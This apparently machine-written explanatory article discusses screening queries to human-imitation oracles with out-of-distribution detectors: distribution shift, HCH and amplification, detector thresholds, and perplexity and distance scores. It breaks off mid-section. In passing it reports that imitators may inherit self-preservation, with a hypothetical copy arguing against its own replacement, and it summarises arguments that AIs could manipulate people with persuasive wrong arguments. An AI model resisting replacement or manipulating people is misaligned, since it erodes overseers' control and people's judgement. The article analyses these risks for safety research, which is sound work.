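# Out-of-Distribution Detection on Queries to Human-Imitation Oracles

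## What is a human-imitation oracle, and why screen its queries?

A human-imitation oracle is a machine-learning model trained to answer questions as a particular person or group of people would. It only answers questions and does not run experiments or control machinery. The model is called the imitator, the person it copies is the demonstrator, and a question put to the imitator is a query. AI safety researchers are interested in imitators because a faithful copy of a sensible person should be about as safe as that person. However, the copy is faithful only on questions that resemble the ones it learned from. Out-of-distribution detection is a branch of machine learning that develops ways to recognise inputs unlike a model's training data. Such a detector would check each query before it reached the imitator and send the doubtful ones to the demonstrator instead, which is called deferral.

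Suppose a structural biologist has spent ten years answering colleagues' written questions, such as which of two protein structures fits the data better or whether to repeat an experiment that gave a surprising result. Her archive holds 20,000 questions and her answers. Engineers train a language model on the archive until it produces the kind of answer she would write.

That archive came from the stream of questions that reached her and her way of answering them. Some kinds of question were common in the stream, others were rare, and most conceivable ones never appeared. T(x) is the probability that the stream yields query x, and H(y|x) is the probability that she gives answer y to query x. Together, T and H define the training distribution. The imitator gives answer y to query x with probability Q(y|x), and training adjusts Q to make the archive's answers as probable as possible. A difference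 between Q and H therefore raises the training loss a lot on queries that came up often and not at all on queries that never came up.

### The argument that imitation is safe

Let B be the set of answers to a query x that would lead to disaster if someone acted on them. The biologist gives such an answer with probability H(B|x), which is tiny for a careful person. Let δ(x) be the total variation distance between Q and H on x, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to the same set of answers. Then Q(B|x) is at most H(B|x) + δ(x), so the copy almost never gives a disastrous answer if the biologist almost never does and δ(x) is small.

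Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply the argument to human extinction, the most extreme outcome. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept extinction. A model that took control and then let everyone die would be a very poor imitation in both respects, and easy to tell from a person. An advanced imitator will probably imitate people well, so anyone who predicts the opposite needs to explain carefully how training a model to be indistinguishable from humans could go so wrong.

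Most of the paper answers six such accounts from other writers, most of which involve a subroutine inside the imitator taking over its behaviour. A different argument, which Cohen and Hutter take from David Krueger, is that "do this task optimally" is often a simpler description than "do this task as a human would", so a learner might explain some human behaviour by the simpler description and then act on it. They reply that a learner has to fit all of its data, and that a model in which people behave like people nearly everywhere but like perfect optimisers in a few special contexts is needlessly complicated. They do not offer the same reassurance about reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which they regard as a serious danger.

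### Where the copy stops being accurate

The whole argument depends on δ(x), but training keeps δ(x) small only on average over the queries that T produces. Suppose that average is 0.001. In use, the imitator's queries come from a different distribution, D. If D makes no query more than w times as probable as T did, the average gap in use is at most 0.001 × w. This bound is 0.01 for w = 10, but for w = 1,000 it is 1, which rules nothing out. If D can produce a query that T never could, no value of w meets the condition, so the bound doesn't apply.

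Even with w = 1, a small average gap does not rule out a much higher rate of disastrous answers. If the biologist would give a disastrous answer once in a billion queries, a copy with an average gap of 0.001 could still give one once in a thousand, though the error may well fall on harmless answers instead.

The change from T to D is an instance of distribution shift, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines, for prediction tasks, as a difference between training and deployment in the joint distribution of inputs and correct outputs. This includes cases where the queries look the same but the right answers have changed. If the biologist loses faith in a laboratory method, her old answers about it no longer match what she would say now, and inspecting a query's wording won't reveal the change. Not every shift is harmful, since the effect depends on which features changed and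 how robust the system is to those changes.

A model's confidence may not fall when its accuracy does, which makes distribution shift harder to notice from the answers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda, gives the example of a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings that makes many mistakes on noisy ones, often with high confidence.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that even an ideal Bayesian learner has this problem. The paper's imitator considers every computer program that could have generated the demonstrator's behaviour, and gives a program of length L bits a starting weight of 2^−L. Suppose one program predicts the biologist well, and a second matches it until some event E occurs, perhaps the first query about a newly discovered class of molecule, then follows a quite different policy. If the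 extra instructions take 20 bits (an unrealistically short length, to keep the numbers simple), the second program starts with about a millionth of the first one's weight. Data from before E can't change that ratio, because the two programs make identical predictions until then. So when E occurs, the imitator still gives a probability on the order of one in a million to behaviour that the biologist would never show.

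A larger archive helps less than one would expect. As simple novelties enter the archive, the ones left take more bits to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one left grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. A low training loss is not much protection either. If the biologist never gives a certain answer to a query and the imitator gives it one time in 200, the imitator's expected loss on that query is only about 0.005 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information) higher than a perfect copy's.

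Cohen and Hutter co-wrote both papers, and the two are compatible. The cumbersome hypothesis that they dismiss in reply to Krueger closely resembles the second program above. It is improbable, which may be good enough for an imitator that answers a moderate number of ordinary questions. The 2024 paper concerns a reinforcement learning agent that seeks out and amplifies such improbable behaviour. As a remedy, it proposes an imitator that defers when uncertain, modelled on an algorithm from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). Small probabilities also add up over very many queries, and the leading plans for getting more out of an imitator than one scientist could offer would involve that many.

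### Harder questions and machine-written queries

Such plans exist because a copy of a biologist is at best as good as the biologist. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that there is no reason to expect a model trained purely by imitation to generalise beyond the ability of the people it imitates. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) disputes that imitation keeps a system at human level, partly because present models learn from nearly all written text instead of one person's, and partly because software can search and use tools much faster than people can. An imitation of one biologist would still have the speed advantage, and it can be copied. A laboratory can run a thousand copies at once, but must then decide how to organise them.

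Paul Christiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, a post first published in January 2016, describes an ideal form of such an organisation. A human can put questions to a machine that answers exactly as that same human would if they had access to the machine. The human can thus consult a copy, who can consult a further copy, and so on. Christiano calls this process HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". To explain why a drug works in mice but fails in patients, the biologist might ask one copy whether the drug binds to the human form of the target protein and another whether the human liver breaks it down too fast. Each copy answers directly or splits its question again. The copies must do some of the work themselves, because a question that everyone passes on unchanged never gets answered.

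In the discussion below the post, a commenter proposed a tree of ten levels in which each person thinks for one day and may ask ten questions of the level beneath. Christiano guessed that such a tree could get from no calculus to general relativity, though he acknowledged that most people are less optimistic. The commenter doubted this, arguing that a day is too short to become fluent in calculus. A full tree would contain 1,111,111,111 people, and all but the one at the top would be answering a question that another copy wrote.

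No one can build HCH, but engineers can train a model towards it. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) defines imitative amplification as a repeated cycle of two steps. First, a human answers questions with the help of the current model M. Then M is trained to imitate the answers of the human and model together. The model reaches HCH only if it becomes a perfect predictor over all possible inputs, which would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time, so any model trained in practice will differ from HCH on some inputs.

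*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a working system along these lines with two models. X answers questions, and H′ imitates the human's part of the job, which is to pick subquestions and combine the answers. The human works through a sample of questions with X's help while the system records every decision, and H′ learns from the records. H′ and X together then answer many more questions, and X trains on the results. X's answers are random at first, but it soon learns the simple ones that the human can give unaided. H′ and X can then use those to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns to answer progressively harder ones as this repeats.

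Distribution shift enters this scheme at two points. The training questions have to cover the ones users care about and every subquestion that comes up in answering them, which Christiano and colleagues leave to the system's designer to arrange. H′ also has to predict how the human will react to answers from X, so it needs constant retraining as X changes. Their experiments do not test either difficulty rigorously, because the five tasks were algorithmic, such as finding the distance between two points in a graph, a hand-written program stood in for the human, and the starting set of questions was already suitable. Still, the system learned from tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of solved examples.

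The biologist's colleagues wrote every question in her archive, but in an amplified system, copies of her write most of the queries, and no person need ever read them. If one copy words a subquestion strangely, the next copy may answer outside the range where it is accurate, and its answer goes back up the tree as if she had given it. Hubinger notes in passing that, in his version, the model may take the human's place in the team more often when it is more confident. This could serve as a basis for a safeguard, but it requires a way to measure the model's uncertainty on each query.

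### The parts of a detector

A detector needs a score, a threshold and an action. It gives each query a score, which is higher for stranger queries. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the standard definition: a text is out-of-distribution if its probability density under the process that generated the training inputs falls below some small value ε. Nobody can compute that density exactly, so the score is a proxy for it. The detector flags a query when its score passes the threshold, which researchers commonly set so that the detector accepts 95% of unseen normal examples. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava et al., 2026) mentions blocking the response or reporting the conversation for review as possible actions, but the natural action for an imitator is deferral.

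Two rates describe how well the detector works. The false positive rate is the share of harmless queries it flags, and recall is the share of bad queries it flags. Suppose the biologist's imitator receives 10,100 queries and would give a seriously wrong answer to 100 of them. The figures below are invented and assume that each deferral takes ten minutes of her time.

| Threshold | Harmless queries flagged (of 10,000) | Bad queries flagged (of 100) | Bad queries missed | Her time |
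|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 500 (5%) | 80 (80%) | 20 | 97 hours |
| 6 | 100 (1%) | 55 (55%) | 45 | 26 hours |
| 8 | 10 (0.1%) | 25 (25%) | 75 | 6 hours |

Lowering the threshold from 8 to 4 catches 55 more bad queries and takes her about 90 more hours. Only a better score can catch more bad queries without taking more of her time. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) restates the classical result that, at any given false positive rate, no score catches more out-of-distribution queries than the likelihood ratio, which is a query's density among out-of-distribution inputs divided by its density among normal ones. Designers of real detectors cannot use this ratio because they do not know in advance what the out-of-distribution queries will look like.

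The rates also depend on which harmless queries are counted. Feng and colleagues set their threshold to flag 1% of familiar, safe conversations. They also keep a separate set of harmless but unfamiliar conversations, made by translating ordinary ones into Swahili, because a detector that looks for unfamiliar inputs may flag many of them. In the billion-person tree described above, even a 1% false positive rate would send the biologist some 11 million deferrals for a single user question.

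### Where the idea came from

In 2016, Taylor, Yudkowsky and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which lists eight open problems. The first is "inductive ambiguity identification" and the second is "robust human imitation", a general form of the biologist's case. A system receives a series of questions in ordinary language and has to answer each as one particular human would, given a large body of that human's earlier answers. Taylor and colleagues asked how to train it with a statistical guarantee that it eventually gives good answers robustly. They also asked for a measure of success on which a better imitation always scores higher.

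The first problem is how a system can recognise cases that its training data do not settle and refer them to a person. Taylor and colleagues present human imitation as an extension of this idea. If a system should consult a human when in doubt, one might make "do what a trusted human would have done" its whole objective. They wanted guarantees that, after some period, the system would make no significant mistakes, and they rejected methods that are right 95% of the time because a single error could be too many. The closest approach they found to this standard was KWIK ("Knows What It Knows") learning, in which a learner answers only when all the hypotheses it still considers plausible agree.

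Taylor and colleagues illustrate ambiguity with an old story, possibly a fable, about an army's neural network for telling Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did very well, but then someone noticed that all the Soviet tanks in the photographs were in sunshine and all the American ones were under cloud. The network had learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. They wanted a system that would recognise that its data included no Soviet tanks on cloudy days and ask about them.

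Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* adds that asking about borderline cases is not enough. A system that had learned to classify by brightness would show its user pixel fields of middling brightness, learn that none of them was a tank, and end up with a more exact version of the wrong rule. It has to find the second rule that fits the data equally well. The biologist's archive could contain the same kind of ambiguity. Suppose she always advised caution about results from one laboratory, which had always used an outdated method. If a new query describes a result that the laboratory obtained with a modern method, the archive does not determine what she would answer, even though every word of the query is familiar.

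## Which failures must a query detector catch?

The phrase "out of distribution" tends to conflate three conditions that can occur separately. A query is unfamiliar if it is unlike the training queries. An imitator's answer is unfaithful if it differs from what the demonstrator would say. The demonstrator is mistaken if her own answer would be bad. For example, the query about the laboratory's modern method looks like hundreds of others in the biologist's archive, but the copy may answer it wrongly. The copy can also give a good answer to a query that looks like nothing in the archive. The table gives an invented query for each combination.

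| Query to the biologist's copy | Unfamiliar? | Unfaithful? | Is she mistaken? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two structures fits these data better? | No | No | No | The copy picks the better one, as she would |
| The same question, written as a limerick | Yes | No | No | The copy again picks the better one |
| Which of two structures fits these data worse? | No | Yes | No | The copy overlooks the last word and names the better one |
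| Does this newly discovered molecule bind to the protein? | Yes | Yes | No | She would say that nobody knows yet, but the copy says yes |
| Should we continue a project that has failed for two years? | No | No | Yes | Both say yes because of the money already spent |
| Does this new argument justify skipping the toxicity test? | Yes | No | Yes | The argument is wrong but persuades both |
| How many samples does this experiment need? | No | Yes | Yes | She gives too low a number out of habit, but the copy gives the right one |
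| Should we release a vaccine that spreads by itself among bats? | Yes | Yes | Yes | She would approve a hasty trial, but the copy approves immediate release |

A detector of unfamiliar queries wrongly stops the harmless limerick and passes the question about the worse structure. A detector of unfaithful answers handles both correctly, but it wrongly stops the correct sample size and passes the failing project.

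The argument that imitation is safe depends on the copy being faithful, meaning that δ(x), the gap between its answers and the biologist's, is small. It also depends on the demonstrator rarely making disastrous mistakes. Detectors mostly measure unfamiliarity because engineers can compute it from the archive of past queries. They can't know what the biologist would say to a new query without asking her, and the copy is meant to spare her that work.

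### When unfamiliarity can stand in for unfaithfulness

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction for image recognition. It calls an input "out of model scope" if the model gets it wrong. Which inputs are out of scope depends on the particular model and changes when engineers retrain it, whereas unfamiliarity depends only on the task and the training data.

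They then measured what share of a model's errors a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would catch. They took networks that other researchers had trained on three standard image collections, and mixed each collection's ordinary test images with nine sets of unfamiliar ones. They knew which set every image came from, so they could simulate a detector that never confused ordinary images with unfamiliar ones. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, this detector caught a median of less than 93% of the errors, because it missed the errors on ordinary images. It caught a smaller share when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or pixelated versions of ordinary ones, or when an attacker had altered them to fool the network.

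The share of errors that a detector of unfamiliar queries can catch depends heavily on the mix of queries. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 queries are unfamiliar, and that the biologist's copy gets 30% of those wrong but only 1% of the familiar ones. It makes 150 errors on unfamiliar queries and 95 on familiar ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar queries would catch 61% of the errors, and 350 of its 500 deferrals would be unnecessary.

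A simple inequality shows what has to hold for familiarity to be a good substitute. Let x′ be the archive query nearest to a new query x, and let d be the distance between them on some measure of similarity. Suppose that moving a query by one unit changes the biologist's distribution of answers by at most L_H, and the copy's by at most L_Q, both in total variation distance. The triangle inequality then gives

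δ(x) ≤ δ(x′) + (L_H + L_Q) × d.

If the gap at x′ is 0.01, L_H and L_Q are both 0.02, and the new query x is three units from x′, the gap at x is at most 0.13. A short distance therefore guarantees a faithful answer only if the copy is accurate at x′ and neither the biologist's answers nor the copy's change abruptly between similar queries.

Both requirements can fail. The copy may have learned x′ badly, or the biologist may have changed her mind about it since she wrote the archive. In either case, the gap is large even at a distance of zero. Replacing "better" with "worse" in a query reverses her answer, although most measures of wording place the two queries close together, so L_H is very large. A different measure could place them far apart, but to choose it, the engineers would have to know which features of a query her answers depend on, which is most of what the copy is supposed to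 learn.

Many detectors don't measure unfamiliarity well either. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that detectors built from a trained classifier instead test whether the input's internal features lie far from those of the training data, or whether the model is unsure which label to choose. In one demonstration, they trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had not needed to learn the features that separate dogs from cats, so its internal features for the two overlapped. A standard distance score ranked a random dog as stranger than a random familiar image only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

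A copy is more likely to be wrong when its uncertainty is high, but high uncertainty can also be correct. Li and colleagues also found high uncertainty on ordinary photographs that contained several objects, where more than one label was right. Similarly, if the biologist would be torn between two structures, a faithful copy should give each one the same probability that she would choose it. Flagging that uncertainty would only send her a question that the copy had handled correctly.

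In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) want to keep the two kinds of check separate. In their scheme, a detector of unfamiliar inputs checks only the input, before the model runs. A detector that uses the model's internal features or output runs afterwards, and engineers judge it by how many of the model's errors it catches. An alarm based on the model's internal features could mean that the input was unfamiliar or that the model made an error on an ordinary one, so it is weak evidence that the input was unfamiliar.

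They add a third check, against a written specification of the conditions the system is meant to handle. For an aircraft that finds the runway by camera, the specification includes permitted ranges of position and angle during the approach. They found that only about 64% of the 12,212 images in an existing training collection fell within those ranges. The biologist's institute could similarly list the kinds of question the copy may answer, and might find that much of the archive falls outside the list.

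The practical lesson for choosing a detector is to score it on how well it catches errors. Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors, and one was clearly the best at catching the network's errors but did not stand out at catching unfamiliar images. Fitting that detector only to training images that the network classified correctly raised the share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%, and very slightly lowered the share of its alarms that were real errors. An institute could score and fit a detector for an imitator in the same way by holding back some archive questions, comparing the imitator's answers with the biologist's, and fitting the detector only to the questions where they match.

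### What makes an answer reliable

Scoring a detector on whether it catches errors requires a correct answer to compare the imitator's answer with. This could be what the biologist would say or what is true. What she would say seems easier to establish, because one can ask her. There is no comparable test for whether a query is unfamiliar. When Guérin and colleagues brightened test images in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and then 38%, but the definition of out-of-distribution doesn't specify at which step the images began to qualify.

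But what she would say depends on conditions such as how long she has, whether she can look things up or consult colleagues, how the question is worded and when she answers. A protocol, P, specifies all these conditions, and H_P(y|x) is the probability that she gives answer y to query x under P. The imitator is reliable on x, relative to P and a tolerance ε, if the total variation distance between Q and H_P on x is at most ε. The definition compares distributions of answers because one person can give different answers to the same question.

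People fairly often give different answers when asked the same question twice. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, asked 2,058 Americans about 500 questions and later repeated 88 of them, mostly from experiments on judgement and choice. The two sets of answers agreed by 82% on average, on a scale that gives partial credit for close numerical answers. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, asked 1,052 Americans questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of attitudes, and repeated them two weeks later. Participants gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. An expert answering questions in her own field may well be more consistent.

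This inconsistency complicates the usual way of grading a copy, which is to count how often it matches the person. Suppose the biologist would say "repeat the experiment" 80% of the time and "don't" 20% of the time. A perfect copy, which draws its answers from the same distribution, matches her 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A copy that always says "repeat" matches her 80% of the time, although it never says "don't" and its distance from her true distribution is 0.2. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that language-model copies of the people in the Twin-2K-500 data reach 71.7% accuracy, or about 87.7% of the rate at which those people agree with themselves. A copy that always gave each person's most likely answer could score above 100% on the same scale, so the 87.7% does not measure how faithful the copies are.

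The true gap on a single query is hard to measure. With two possible answers, estimating the biologist's probabilities to within about ten percentage points takes roughly a hundred independent answers, and she would remember the question long before then. No amount of asking could confirm that she gives a disastrous answer less than once in a billion times. In practice, engineers can estimate unfaithfulness only as an average over many queries, but a detector has to evaluate each query separately.

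Two queries that mean the same thing can also have different faithful answers if they are worded differently. Toubia and colleagues reproduced the well-known framing effect, in which people's preference between two options shifts when the same outcomes are described as losses instead of gains. A copy that ignored the framing would be unfaithful, though many people would prefer its answers.

Time and help are harder to fix because they change what counts as a mistake. The biologist might advise continuing the failing project if she has ten minutes, but advise stopping it if she has a month and two critical colleagues. If the institute chooses the month-long protocol as its standard, a copy that gives her hasty answer is being unfaithful, not reproducing a human mistake, and a detector could in principle catch it. But the archive contains only ten-minute answers, so neither the copy nor the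 detector has learned what the month would have changed. The institute would have to pay for some month-long answers to find out.

### Mistakes that a faithful copy repeats

A perfect detector of unfaithful answers flags x exactly when the gap between Q and H_P exceeds ε. If the copy is exact, the gap is zero and the detector never flags anything, however bad the biologist's answers are. In the safety argument's bound, the detector limits only δ(x) and does not change the biologist's own rate of disastrous answers. If a persuasive bad argument would lead her to approve a dangerous shortcut 30% of the time, an exact copy would also approve it 30% of the time.

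Deferral doesn't help in these cases because it hands the query to the same person who would make the mistake. The institute would need another response, such as giving her more time, asking a different expert or declining to answer. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of when language models should decline to answer, allows for such cases by treating human values as a ground for declining, separate from the query and the model's abilities.

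How much this matters depends on how often sensible people go badly wrong on unusual questions. The computer engineer Wei Dai argued in 2018 that they may do so very often. Machine-learning systems fail under distribution shift and on adversarial examples, which are inputs chosen because they cause errors, and Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be different. People formed their values in a narrow range of situations, and outside that range the values may give essentially random answers. Dai had previously thought of human failures as rare, like software bugs, but came to suspect that people behave sensibly only in a small range of situations and badly outside it.

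Dai described two ways AI could push people out of that region. An AI that sincerely tries to help might do it by accident, by giving people power faster than their moral development can keep up, inventing options as hard to resist as addictive games, or producing moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Other AIs might do it deliberately, for owners who want to change people's minds. Dai thought attackers would have an advantage because they can easily measure success by checking whether the target has accepted the new values. Defenders have to tell manipulation apart from useful information, and nobody has a comparable test for that. Anyone training a detector of human mistakes would be short of labelled examples for the same reason.

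In the discussion that followed, one researcher thought the analogy was weaker than it looked. People's quick intuitions would probably fail in strange environments, but people can also reason slowly and notice that something is wrong, and explicit reasoning has worked far outside the conditions in which humans evolved. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but pointed out that both can err in the same direction, as when people reason towards what they already want to believe. The check might often work against other humans but still fail against a much more powerful search for arguments, and Dai gave Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as cases where it had failed even against human persuaders. The researcher agreed, on balance, that persuasive but wrong arguments are a human counterpart of adversarial examples.

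In a related discussion, another commenter took almost the opposite view and trusted gut feeling over reflection. The commenter argued that reflection can lead anywhere, and that gut feeling is what stops someone whose theory of society calls for killing a whole class of people. This disagreement affects the choice of protocol. If slow reasoning is the safeguard, the month-long answer is a better standard than the ten-minute one, but if gut feeling is the safeguard, extra time may make some answers worse.

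Other commenters questioned whether the problem made sense, asking how a person's values could be wrong if those values are the standard. Someone facing two completely alien situations might be indifferent between them. Dai had no formal answer, but thought some values were less arbitrary than others. For example, a value learned from familiar situations in childhood is less arbitrary than one caused by a cosmic ray striking the brain. The objection has force for questions of pure value but much less for the toxicity test, because skipping the test could poison patients and the biologist would regret her answer by her own standards.

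The mistakes that a better protocol could prevent are those that people recognise only afterwards, or that someone else recognises first. Another commenter overlooked these in arguing that the problem has no solution if people can never recognise the situations in which their values misfire, and that if they can, their full values were never vulnerable.

Some of the disagreement was about priorities. One researcher accepted that people behave badly on some inputs, but thought the available solutions were quite different from those for machine learning, and that it was more useful to work on AI that tries to do what its users want. They suggested that an AI could answer to an idealised version of a person, or to people in a safe environment, instead of to people as they are. Dai replied that even idealised humans might not be perfectly safe. Christiano's proposal of security amplification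 addresses the same weakness and aims to make harmful inputs harder to find.

An experiment on perception shows that a search can find surprising weak points in human judgement, at least at a glance. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo trained image classifiers to resist small alterations, then searched for alterations that changed the classifications, with a size limit at least three times higher. The altered images also changed what people reported seeing when they looked for up to 0.8 seconds. These alterations were less than a quarter of the typical difference between two photographs, and random alterations of the same size had no effect on people. The experiment did not test whether similar weak points remain after a person has thought for a month, which is the main uncertainty in Dai's argument.

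### Drives copied along with the answers

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues raise a related objection to imitation itself. They argue that a model trained to imitate human writing will plausibly also imitate human drives, including self-preservation, in ways its designers neither specified nor control. They add that later rewarding the model for answers that please human evaluators would make this worse.

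The biologist's copy could inherit such a drive from her. If the institute asked whether to close her laboratory, she would defend it because she has a stake in it, and a faithful copy would do the same. A perfect detector of unfaithful answers would not flag that answer. The drive could also come from the general text on which engineers trained the language model before they gave it her archive. If the copy argued against being replaced when she would have approved the replacement, its answer would be unfaithful and a good detector could catch it.

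Michael Cohen co-wrote both this paper and *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, but the two differ in emphasis. Cohen and Hutter are reassured that the human drive for self-preservation has not yet led anyone to take control of the world. Bengio and colleagues worry about human-like drives combined with superhuman capabilities. One copy working at the biologist's speed gives little cause for that worry, but a thousand fast copies with the same interests to defend give more, even if each is a faithful imitation.

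They propose an alternative, called Scientist AI, that would separate what the demonstrator says from what is true. It would record "the biologist wrote that the drug binds to the protein" separately from "the drug binds to the protein", and treat the second statement as an unknown fact that may help explain the first. The system would predict her behaviour when asked what she would write, but when asked whether the drug binds, it would estimate the truth from all the evidence, so it need not reproduce her mistakes or motives.

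The proposal is mostly theoretical so far. Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for the step that sorts claims from facts but give no algorithm for it, and they say the assumption that factual explanations will win out over imitation still needs to be validated. Their safety result does not cover adversarial queries or harm from honest errors caused by too little data, so unfamiliar queries would remain a problem. The proposal is least helpful for questions with no settled factual answer. On contested moral questions, they say that the system, like human scientists, has no guarantee of reaching the truth, and many questions that begin "should we" are partly of this kind.

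## Can probability or distance scores recognise an unfamiliar query?

The least demanding detectors need only the biologist's existing archive. Engineers fit a statistical model to the archive's questions, then measure how improbable a new query is under that model or how far it lies from the old ones. They usually use perplexity to measure improbability and Mahalanobis distance to measure distance. Both measures catch some failures that other checks miss, but either can give a strange query a normal score.

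### How the two scores work

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. If a query x has n tokens x₁, …, xₙ, its perplexity is

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ).

Suppose the four tokens of a short query have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If the last token is instead a protein name with a probability of 1/64, the perplexity doubles to 8. A model trained on the archive's questions gives low perplexity to wording like that of the biologist's colleagues.

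Mahalanobis distance uses the model's activations, which are the numbers its layers compute as it processes a text. Engineers run every archive query through the model and record a vector of activations, h, for each. They then compute the mean vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the activations vary and how they vary together. The distance of a new query is

d(h) = √( (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) ).

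For example, if two uncorrelated activations have a mean of zero and variances of 1 and 100, the point (4, 0) has a Mahalanobis distance of √(16/1) = 4 from the mean, and the point (0, 10) has a distance of √(100/100) = 1. The second point is farther from the mean in ordinary distance, 10 compared with 4, but closer in Mahalanobis distance, because archive queries often differ from the mean by 10 in the second activation and rarely differ by 4 in the first.

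A distance score based on a single mean works badly when the archive covers separate subjects. If half the questions concern protein structures and half concern laboratory safety, the mean lies between the two groups, and a query that resembles neither could get a distance near zero. The common version for classifiers, which Li and colleagues examine, fits one mean per class and measures the distance to the nearest. Engineers could do the same by sorting the archive into subjects and fitting a mean to each.

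Ranking queries by their Mahalanobis distance d is the same as ranking them by probability density under a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution fitted to the activations, because the logarithm of that density is a constant minus d²/2. Problems with density therefore affect both scores.

### Why a probable query can still be foreign

Generative models, which learn the density of their training data, can give higher likelihood to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones, although researchers had widely expected density to be a sound basis for telling them apart. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reported that models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of things like dogs, trucks and horses, gave higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own pictures. This happened with three different designs of model. It also happened with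 other pairs of collections, including when models trained on pictures of clothing were tested on handwritten digits.

The paper traced the effect partly to the means and variances of the two collections. Suppose a model correctly describes data with a mean of zero and a variance of 1 in each of 1,000 dimensions. Those data get an average log-density of −500 plus a constant. Foreign data with the same mean but a variance of 0.25 average much higher, at −125 plus the same constant, because they stay closer to the centre. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the failure is most likely when the foreign data are "simpler" than the training data, as house numbers arguably are.

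Later work confirmed the problem and looked for ways around it. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) recommended comparing a deep model's results with a plain Gaussian's, and possibly avoiding several popular designs for this purpose until someone solved the problem. Newer models can fail too. Li and colleagues scored images with a diffusion transformer, a type of image generator, trained on ImageNet. It did reasonably well at recognising photographs of plants and animals from another collection as unfamiliar, but failed badly on close-up photographs of textures. When they added noise to the textures, the model often reconstructed them accurately, although it had never trained on them.

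A good language model could have the same weakness. A query about tax law in plain English may be easier to predict, token by token, than a typical archive query full of protein names. The tax query would then have lower perplexity, even though nobody ever asked the biologist about tax.

The most probable point can also be a very unusual one. In a standard Gaussian with 1,000 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, about e⁵⁰⁰ times higher than at a distance of 31.6. Yet nearly all samples lie between 29 and 34 from the centre, because there is far more volume at that distance. A sample at the centre would be extremely unusual, but its Mahalanobis distance would be zero. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, even though that sequence would almost never occur.

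Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed testing whether an input is typical, meaning that its log-density is close to the average log-density of the training distribution. The test therefore flags inputs that are too probable as well as those that are too improbable. In the example above, it would flag the foreign data for scoring −125 where −500 is normal. The test detected the foreign collections in several of the hard cases from 2018.

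Typicality still depends on what is measured, as Li and colleagues point out. In the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, the centre is extremely atypical by its distance from the origin but typical by the average of its coordinates, which should be near zero. The point whose coordinates all equal 1 is typical by distance, at √1,000 (about 31.6) from the origin, but its average coordinate is more than 31 standard deviations from zero. The data don't determine which of the two measurements a detector should use.

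Ganguly, Singh and colleagues apply typicality to language-model prompts in *Trust The Typical* (2026). Their detector uses the distances between neighbouring prompts in a space of meanings to learn where acceptable prompts lie, and flags prompts that deviate from the pattern. It achieves state-of-the-art results on 18 benchmarks without training on any harmful examples. This is good evidence that typicality helps block harmful prompts, but weaker evidence for the biologist's case, because her copy can also fail on harmless queries about ordinary subjects, such as the one about which structure fits the data worse.

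### How the choice of scale changes the answer

The third problem would remain even if engineers knew the true density. Density measures probability per unit of space, so stretching or compressing the space changes it. If z = f(x) is a new scale that preserves all the information in x, the density at z is the old density divided by the absolute value of the slope of f (or, in several dimensions, of its Jacobian determinant, which measures the change in volume).

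Suppose x is the share of technical words in a query, and its density in the archive is 2x for x between 0 and 1. One engineer records x, another records x², and a third records x⁴.

| Share of technical words | Density on the x scale | Density on the x² scale | Density on the x⁴ scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.62 |

The three engineers have the same archive and a perfect density model. The first engineer's detector rates the query with few technical words as stranger, the second rates the two queries as equally strange, and the third rates the query with many technical words as stranger.

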